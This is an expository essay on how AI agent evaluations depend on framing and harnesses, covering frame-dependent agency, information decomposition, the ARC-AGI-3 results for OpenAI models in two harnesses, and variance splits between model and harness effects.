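Jiang assumes that there is an agent and asks where it ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices that the system's properties don't determine. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and build on a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions. Each condition requires a commitment from whoever applies it, and the four commitments together make up a "reference frame".

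| Condition | What the system must have | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary between it and its surroundings | Where the boundary runs |
| Source of action | Actions that originate within it | The variables in a causal model |
| Normativity | A goal | A principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones |
| Adaptivity | Outputs that respond to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count |

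For individuality, Abel and colleagues cite Jiang and an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it. For normativity, they point out that almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. Observed behaviour cannot rule such goals out, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

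Adaptivity is the condition that bears most directly on language models. A model with fixed weights is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each input. Whether an observer calls it adaptive depends on whether they count any change in output as adaptation or require the rule itself to change.

For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on earlier work that uses causal models. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. In its simplest example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.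 If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these two results swap. A mouse that learns of the change will switch sides, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The formal version adds a "mechanism" variable for each ordinary variable, representing the rule that produces it. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule responds. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter cuts the link between its position and the cheese. If the decision rule then no longer responds to how slippery the ice is, the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

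The result depends on which variables the causal model contains. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most trained policies, which would change only with retraining. A model M with a file of notes N is harder to classify. If the harness records in N that a command has started to delete files, and M reads the note and stops using the command, then M and N together have adapted without any change to the weights.

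Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They offer no formal proof and no mathematical definition of a reference frame, though they suspect the materials for both already exist. Their four supporting claims vary in strength. The claim about the source of action is only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes disagree, while the conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency. The evidence supports that conclusion if it means that a measurement always presupposes a frame, but doesn't show that plausible frames always disagree.

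### Is every frame equally good?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. They have a good case if they mean that the system doesn't dictate the choice. The claim that no frame is better than another would be much stronger, and one of Kenton and colleagues' examples counts against it.

The example is a learning system in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. A detailed causal model shows two agents, because the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor aims at a high rating from the critic. A coarser model, which leaves out some of the variables, shows a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a diagram that keeps the detailed variables but doesn't treat the actor as an agent, because a standard analysis of it implies, falsely, that the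 system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. An observer can therefore describe the system accurately as one agent or two, but some descriptions of it are still wrong.

Some of the dependence on frames may come from the method rather than from agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids the problem by using a definition that doesn't need these variables. A forum post titled *discovering agents* makes a related complaint, that the formalism doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. Like Jiang's boundary-invariant analysis, the revised definition suggests checking whether a better definition would remove an answer's dependence on the frame before accepting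 that dependence.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If a system needs an external agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent presumably needs another one, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for the view that drawing a boundary brings an agent into existence, but it seems less serious for a claim about measurement. An evaluator can decide whether to count a thermostat's designers as part of the system without anyone first drawing a boundary around the evaluator.

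Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that calling something an agent is justified when doing so is useful. By this criterion, some frames would be better than others for a given purpose.

### One bit from two parts

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose using partial information decomposition to measure how much of an outcome depends on components working together, which neither Jiang nor Abel and colleagues measure. The method starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

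Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about an outcome Y. The method splits the total into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red(X₁, X₂; Y) + Un(X₁; Y | X₂) + Un(X₂; Y | X₁) + Syn(X₁, X₂; Y)

Red is redundant information, which either source provides by itself. Each Un term is unique information, which only one source provides. Syn is synergy, the information that the sources provide only together. X₁ alone provides Red plus the first Un term, and X₂ alone provides Red plus the second. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

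The clearest case is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a model has to open a file through a tool. Some models write the folder name before the file name, and some versions of the tool add the folder name automatically. The path is incomplete if neither adds it, and wrong if both do, because the folder name then appears twice.

| Model writes the folder's name (X₁) | Tool adds the folder's name (X₂) | File opens (Y) |
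|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an evaluator tests all four combinations equally often, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and the file opens in half the runs. Someone who knows only which model was running still expects success half the time, so X₁ carries 0 bits about Y. The same is true of X₂. Someone who knows both can predict the outcome with certainty, so X₁ and X₂ together carry 1 bit. None of the four amounts can be negative, so the redundant information and both unique amounts are 0, and the synergy is 1 bit.

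Now suppose the evaluator treats the model and the tool as one component, Z. Z still carries 1 bit about Y, but there is no second part for it to have synergy with, so the behaviour is no longer emergent by Riedl and Rosas's criterion. The total information stays the same when the boundary moves, as does the return of a fixed policy.

The evaluator could also hold X₂ fixed, for example by testing every model with the version of the tool that adds nothing. The file then opens for exactly those models that write the folder's name. X₁ appears to carry the whole bit, and the results look like a ranking of models, but the ranking reverses with the other version of the tool. In the equation, the information that X₁ adds once X₂ is known is the unique information in X₁ plus the synergy, here 0 + 1 = 1 bit. Holding X₁ fixed instead would credit the whole bit to the tool. An evaluator who did both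 and added the results would credit 2 bits to the parts of a system that has only 1.

There are also cases in between. If 90% of the tools in the test add the folder's name, and half the models still write it, X₁ alone carries about 0.53 bits and the synergy falls to about 0.47. Neither the models nor the tools work any differently from before. The amount of synergy therefore depends on the mix of tools in the test as well as on where the evaluator draws the lines between parts. (Experiments that run several models in several harnesses measure something related, the interaction, from the variance of scores.)

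### What the evaluator has to decide first

The exclusive-or case is unusually simple. In general, the total and each source alone give three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the four amounts independently. A common choice is to define the redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), but other definitions can give different answers.

On a task that needs both M and T, the composite succeeds only if both are present (a logical "and"). If an evaluator tosses one fair coin to decide whether to include M and another for T, the outcome has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and each coin alone carries about 0.31 bits about it. The common definition gives 0 bits of unique information, 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.31 bits of redundancy, which is odd because the coins are independent.

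Riedl and Rosas work through another definition, which asks how much a message could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either coin by itself. The best such message indicates whether the coins agree. If they disagree, the composite fails, and if they agree, success and failure are equally likely. On this definition the synergy is only 0.31 bits. Ryan's minimal macrostate for success is {M, T} whichever definition is used. Unlike his rule, the decomposition measures each part's contribution, but the result depends on the definition. Riedl and Rosas report that some of the requirements behind the rival definitions contradict each other, so no definition is best for every purpose. They advise researchers to state which definition they used and to check the result against another.

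The method also becomes unmanageable as the number of parts grows, because the number of separate amounts rises faster than exponentially. Riedl and Rosas regard the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables, and some harnesses in Rombaut's survey would exceed that if each tool were a part. Researchers can examine pairs of parts instead, but pairs can miss synergy entirely. For example, if an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three fair bits are 1, no pair of bits carries any information about it. Researchers can also group the parts, such as by combining the harness with all its tools, but this hides any synergy inside the group, as merging the model and the tool did.

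The theory doesn't specify the parts, the outcome or the period either, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. In the folder example, if Y were the path the model wrote, rather than whether the file opened, the model would carry all the information and the synergy would be 0.

A single study can involve many of these decisions. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten language-model agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and they learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl treated each agent as a part, measured how far its guess was from an equal share of the target, and sorted these differences into two categories. He then measured how well the behaviour of a pair of agents predicted that pair's joint behaviour in the next round. He also ran a test with the whole group's error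 as the outcome, and repeated the analysis with three categories and with another definition of redundancy.

Riedl found evidence of synergy in all three versions of the main experiment, each with 200 groups. The first version gave agents plain instructions, the second gave each agent a persona, and the third gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between the versions, and the study did not try to show that a group does better than a single agent. Riedl and Rosas add that synergy and redundancy in combination predicted success in these groups, but neither did alone.

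## One model in two harnesses: the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026

Few evaluators run a model on the same tasks in two harnesses and publish both scores. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, did this with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. OpenAI had criticised the harness that produced the lower score less than two months earlier.

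### Games without instructions

The foundation describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each environment is a game on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player sees a frame, which is the current state of the grid, and makes one move, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, without being told either. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

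Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 more "semi-private", for testing commercial models through their providers' servers, and another 55 fully private for a competition.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who completed a level as that level's baseline. If the baseline is h and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

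S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15, so an AI that completes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or call tools between moves without lowering its score. But ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn no more than 4%. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on one level also loses its chance at the later ones. A harness that slows a model's learning could therefore make it lose much more than that 4%.

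The official leaderboard used a harness in the broad sense of the word, because ARC Prize's software sent each frame to the model with a short prompt, kept the model's replies and carried out its moves. ARC Prize wrote in its paper that the leaderboard "will not use a harness", but by September it was calling this software the Standard harness.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI looked through Sol's attempts and identified two causes of the low score, both in the harness, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

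The first concerned Sol's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it replies. OpenAI trains its models with this text in the conversation history and runs ChatGPT and Codex the same way, but the official harness discarded it after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI's "retained reasoning" setting keeps the private text available from one turn to the next.

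The second was rolling truncation, in which the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the harness could keep no more than 42 frames. ARC Prize says level 6 of one public game requires about 50 actions. A model that played this level as efficiently as a person would lose the first frames before it finished and have to rely on whatever it had copied into newer notes. Codex normally uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary.

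On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With both settings on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributes part of the reduction to Sol reasoning for less time before each move once it had access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI turned on retained reasoning first, then compaction, and reports that each improved Sol's play. But it gives a score only for the two together, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

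Scores on public games can be misleading. ARC Prize never reports them on its official leaderboard, and it has released a harness that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves. But familiarity with the games would have helped Sol in both harnesses, so it doesn't easily explain the difference in its scores.

### Astra at six reasoning efforts

ARC Prize then ran its own comparison on the semi-private games with a stronger model, Astra. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep during a game. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at all six of Astra's reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

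| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
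| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort appears to matter much more in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter. In Standard, 45.2 points separate "low" from "max", while the best and worst Provider Adapter settings are 3.2 points apart. One game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so the Provider Adapter gap is less than two games. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the order of the six Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. These scores are also so close to 100% that extra reasoning had little room to help. On harder games, effort might matter in that harness too.

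The Standard scores don't rise steadily with reasoning effort. Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" as it did at "low". ARC Prize offers no explanation. At "none", Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. At "low", it may have reasoned privately and lost the results after each move.

At the "none" setting, the score rose by 61.5 points. If Astra really does no private reasoning at this setting, the Provider Adapter had none to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses would have to account for most of the increase. A separate score for each setting would help to identify the cause, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize gives one.

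The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level. Its six runs cost $118,336 in total, against $240,167 for the Standard runs. In both harnesses, "max" was the cheapest setting and "none" the most expensive, probably because a model that reasons more needs fewer moves, and each move requires another paid call that includes the history so far. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for one run. Sol's official run had also exceeded that limit, costing close to $20,000 according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

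ARC Prize also compared speed and token use, counting each game at each effort level as one case. In the 167 cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The runs were also about 3.66 times faster. If Astra played all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 cases, so the token figure leaves out most of them, including every case that Astra failed in the Standard harness.

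### A shared interface or a familiar one

ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and a harness can contain preparation. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one known as the Duke harness. The harness's designers deserve some of the credit for the 97.1%, but their work didn't carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

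The foundation's other reason is that readers can compare providers directly if every model plays through the same minimal interface (a locked-harness protocol). ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The Duke example is good evidence against harnesses that contain strategies for the games, but it has little bearing on retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in its general products. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, drew a similar distinction in reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He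 acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI argues that a test should match how a model was trained and how people use it. If a model has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning, a harness that deletes this reasoning partly tests how well the model works without it. That deletion doesn't happen when someone uses Sol in Codex for a long task, so the 38.3% is the more useful figure for them.

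OpenAI also advises people who are comparing models to rely on evaluations that use its recommended settings. It has an obvious interest in this advice, which raises its own scores and directs developers to its newer interface. And if every provider chooses its own settings, the scores compare models together with their providers' software, so readers cannot tell which company has the better weights. But ARC Prize's own runs make it hard to dismiss the finding as self-serving. Astra gained between 35.9 and 80.5 points from the change of harness, while Sol had gained 25 in OpenAI's test. (ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but its policy gives donors no influence over testing.)

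A shared interface can also favour some models over others. It puts a model that keeps its plans in private reasoning at a much greater disadvantage than one that writes detailed notes in its replies. The Decoder reports a further dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the two companies' models were not tested under equal conditions in July.

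The line between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up behind the providers' interfaces. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside harness around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's model o1. ARC Prize also concedes that models may already use tools behind the interface that it cannot see. A model tested "without a harness" therefore still has whatever help its provider has built into the service by the date of the test.

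ARC Prize decided to publish results from both harnesses and label them, which seems right because the two scores measure different things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two conditions, but its *Results*, a list of models by date, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and doesn't name the harness. It shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6.

### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

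Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, but Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter. With both models in the Standard harness at maximum effort, OpenAI's score rose about eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparing the 7.8% with the 99.9% makes the rise look almost thirteenfold. Many news outlets made that comparison, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that TNW's own launch coverage did too.

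This comparison is fair only if the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September. ARC Prize had made at least two changes earlier in the year, both before Sol's run. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April it replaced the second-best human with the median human as the baseline. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by the start of June it had also rewritten the default prompt to invite models to carry context forward.

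Sol and Astra probably had the same harness. ARC Prize's public material shows no sign that it changed in the months between the two runs. OpenAI's July description of the harness, in which past moves and short notes stay visible, fits ARC Prize's September description. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* still has the model choose one action per reply. But software can change without an announcement, and the September post doesn't mention the 175,000-character limit.

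The published scores also don't show how much of the rise is due to the new model. At maximum effort, changing the model first raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and then changing the harness raises it to 98.6%, so the model adds 54.9 points and the harness adds 35.9. Calculating the split with the harness changed first requires a semi-private score for Sol in the Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize has not published. If Sol had gained 25 points from the harness, as it did on the public games, it would have scored 32.8%, and changing the model would have added the remaining 65.8 points. That is 10.9 points more than the model adds when it is changed first, because the harness would have helped Astra more than Sol. When the model and harness interact in this way, no single split between them is correct.

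Later results suggest that the harness can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard results with 81.2%. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the Provider Adapter. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about 2 points with the Provider Adapter and trails it by about 11 in the Standard harness. This reversal needs confirmation, because the 2-point lead amounts to little more than one game and the Standard figures come from a secondary report. Faisal also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% with the Provider Adapter to 49.8% in the Standard harness, almost 48 points, compared with about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 for Fable 5.2.

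Comparisons can mix task sets as well. The Decoder wrote in July that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the official test on the semi-private games. ARC Prize described the public set as easier than the semi-private set in its paper, but as harder in its later testing policy. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, which supports the paper's description, at least for that model.

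### People without a scratch pad

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure, but does not claim that it is an AGI. The parity claim depends on which people the baseline describes and what resources they had.

The baseline for a level is the median among people who completed it. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline is more demanding than a typical tester's performance. Similarly, when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that most people could finish them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games by the same formula. That is below Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness,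 but the estimate is OpenAI's own and the two figures come from different games.

Neither harness reproduces the situation of the human testers, who had no scratch pad or code interpreter. Astra could write notes in either harness, and ARC Prize found that it developed a compact notation for them. One note listed the coordinates of the controls in a game, including the cell that rotates a piece. A person had to remember such details or find them again. But a person also remembers the plan behind the last move, while the Standard harness removes Astra's private reasoning after each turn. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human case because it keeps that reasoning, but it stores it far more reliably than a person could.

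The difference was greater in PRO-LONG, a harness from an early partner in ARC Prize's efforts to find weaknesses in the benchmark. PRO-LONG gave Astra a sandbox to run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize warns that these conditions differ from those of the human tests, and that the results show the combined performance of the model and its tools.

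The scoring rule makes this caveat especially important. Like the Tetris players who rotate a shape on the screen to see whether it fits, a human tester may need to make a move to find out what it does, and the score counts that move. Once Astra has learned enough rules to write a working copy of the game, it can try any number of moves in the copy without adding to its count. It still has to use real moves to learn the rules, so a low action count is evidence of fast learning, but the count is low partly because Astra can search in its copy, while the testers could do that search only in their heads.

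The action count also excludes cost. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, which comes to roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's runs at maximum effort cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $315 in the Provider Adapter.

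## Controlled experiments: how much of a score comes from the harness

For Sol and Astra, ARC Prize has published semi-private scores for only three of the four combinations of two models and two harnesses. With all four scores, an evaluator can work out how much of the variation comes from the models, how much from the harnesses and how much from particular pairings. Several research teams tested larger grids of models and harnesses in 2026. By one measure, the harness mattered almost eight times as much as the model in one study, and less than a fifth as much on some of the tasks in another. Much of this difference comes from the teams' choice of models and harnesses.

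### Splitting the variance

Suppose model A scores 60 in harness 1 and 40 in harness 2, while model B scores 50 and 60.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Mean | 55 | 50 | 52.5 |

The models' averages lie 2.5 points below and above the overall mean of 52.5. The model component is the average squared deviation, 2.5² = 6.25. The harnesses' averages also lie 2.5 points from the mean, so the harness component is 6.25 too.

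If the two effects added up, A in harness 1 would score 52.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 52.5. It scores 60, 7.5 points more. Each of the other three scores is also 7.5 points above or below what addition would predict, so the interaction component is 7.5² = 56.25. The three components add up to 68.75, the variance of the four scores, and the interaction makes up 82% of it. The ranking also reverses, with A leading by 10 points in harness 1 and B leading by 20 in harness 2.

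Another approach is to hold the model fixed and measure how much its score varies between harnesses. The variance is 100 for model A and 25 for model B, an average of 62.5. With the harness fixed instead, the variance between models is 25 in harness 1 and 100 in harness 2, which also averages 62.5. Each average includes the whole interaction, 56.25, plus 6.25 for the harness component in the first case and the model component in the second. One evaluator could therefore correctly report that changing the harness produces a variance of 62.5 while the model component is only 6.25, and another could correctly report the same figures with "model" and "harness" swapped.

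Real scores also contain rerun noise, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If A scored 62 and then 58 in harness 1, each score would be 2 points from their average. Running every combination several times lets an evaluator measure this noise as a fourth component. With only one run per combination, the evaluator can't separate noise from interaction, since both make a score differ from the sum of the model and harness effects.

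### The Binding Constraint Thesis

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the "Binding Constraint Thesis", which holds that the choice of harness often affects scores on long tasks at least as much as the choice of model. Long tasks here are those that require several steps of tool use, error recovery and context management. The thesis covers only comparable frontier models, so a strong model that beats a weak one in every harness is not a counterexample.

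In their theoretical argument, they treat the harness as the controller in a feedback loop. The model receives only what the harness puts in its input, so it cannot correct an error that the harness leaves out. They argue that a better model may make fewer errors, but that the response to an error is a property of the harness. This last claim seems too strong, because when SWE-agent's linter rejects an edit, the model still has to write a better one. Recovery depends on both the model and the harness, so it is a likely source of interaction between them.

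The thesis is also hard to test because the paper uses "harness variance" (HV) for two different quantities. In the thesis, HV is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, but in the equation that splits the variance, it is the harness component alone. In the example above, the first quantity averages 62.5 and the second is 6.25.

How the interaction is counted affects what would refute the thesis. Zhang and colleagues claim in one passage that the harness component and the interaction together exceed the model component. In another, they say the thesis fails if the average model variance at a fixed harness exceeds the average harness variance at a fixed model. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that this second comparison depends only on the model and harness components, because the interaction is included in both averages. Suppose the model component is 10,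 the harness component 5 and the interaction 8. The thesis holds under the first claim, because the harness component and the interaction add up to 13, which is more than 10. It fails the second test, because the average model variance is 18 (10 + 8) and the average harness variance is only 13 (5 + 8).

Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard evidence includes SWE-bench Pro, a test of longer software repairs. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a shared harness, a range of 4.9 points. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points when it ran in Claude Code, rising from 45.9% to 55.4%. On a small version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. These gaps are large, but different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, and companies have more reason to publish a harness that raises scores than one that doesn't.

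Another of their examples is weaker evidence of interaction than they suggest. Adding a search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of two models. If every model gained between 2.1 and 2.2 points, giving the tool to both models could reverse their order only if their scores were already within 0.1 points of each other.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they tested three models with each of three harnesses and ran every combination twice. The tasks were 100 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. The minimal harness kept the whole history, had no recovery policy and did not check the final patch. The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried failed tool calls. The full harness added checks after each step and could return to an earlier state.

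| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

With the model fixed, the variance in scores across harnesses averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models with the harness fixed (2.37). Splitting the variance of the same scores into components gives 16.67 for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for their interaction. Leaving the interaction out of both variances would raise the ratio to about 30.

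The design favours a high ratio. Zhang and colleagues selected three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, and they built harnesses that differed as much as possible in the features they expected to matter. They acknowledge that they have no independent test of whether models are comparable. If comparable means similar scores, selecting comparable models keeps the model variance small. The grid is still relevant to the top of a leaderboard, where the models are close and readers care about their order. It is less relevant to a buyer choosing between established products, because few of those resemble the minimal harness.

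Zhang and colleagues also find six ranking reversals, where two models swap order between two harnesses, out of a possible nine. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one task in the second of the two runs. The models were tied in the first run.

### Which models and which harnesses

Wang and colleagues found that the model mattered most. They ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, including clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories and work on simulated hospital websites. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and rerun noise for 18%. Averaging three runs leaves some noise in each score, and this method counts that noise as interaction. If the runs vary independently and to the same degree, about half of the interaction's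 12% is noise.

The ratio of average harness variance to average model variance was 0.18 for the calculations and 0.64 for the patient histories, compared with 7.8 in Zhang and colleagues' grid. But the ratio for patient histories rose to 1.45 when Wang and colleagues included only the three models in their main table. Leaving out the other two models, with the same tasks and harnesses, was enough to make the harness variance larger than the model variance.

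Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, published a larger grid of ten models and seven harnesses. Its 274 general tasks simulate office and software work, such as updating a spreadsheet and a report that depends on it. A task can earn partial credit, but a serious safety violation reduces its score to zero. Applying the decomposition to their table of mean scores gives these shares:

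| Included in the calculation | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the harness Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Gemma and Qwen, the two models that Yao and colleagues ran locally, had much lower average scores than the other eight. Leaving them out narrows the differences between models and more than doubles the harness share. Also leaving out Nanobot, which had the lowest average of the seven harnesses, reduces the share to 5%. The harness share therefore depends on which models and harnesses are included, and no single figure shows how much harnesses matter in general.

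The last column combines interaction with noise because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. Some of the interaction is clearly real, since Qwen scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.0 and 71.5. To test whether matching harnesses to models helps, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then compared these choices with a single shared harness on other tasks. Matching raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the mean score by no more than 0.14. Avoiding a bad pairing such as Qwen and Goose can make a large difference, but matching seems to add little to the mean score once an evaluator has a good shared harness.

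*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of models. It tests eight, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's harness. After a statistical adjustment for each benchmark's difficulty, the estimated effects of the models spanned a range of 0.451, which is 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for the harnesses.

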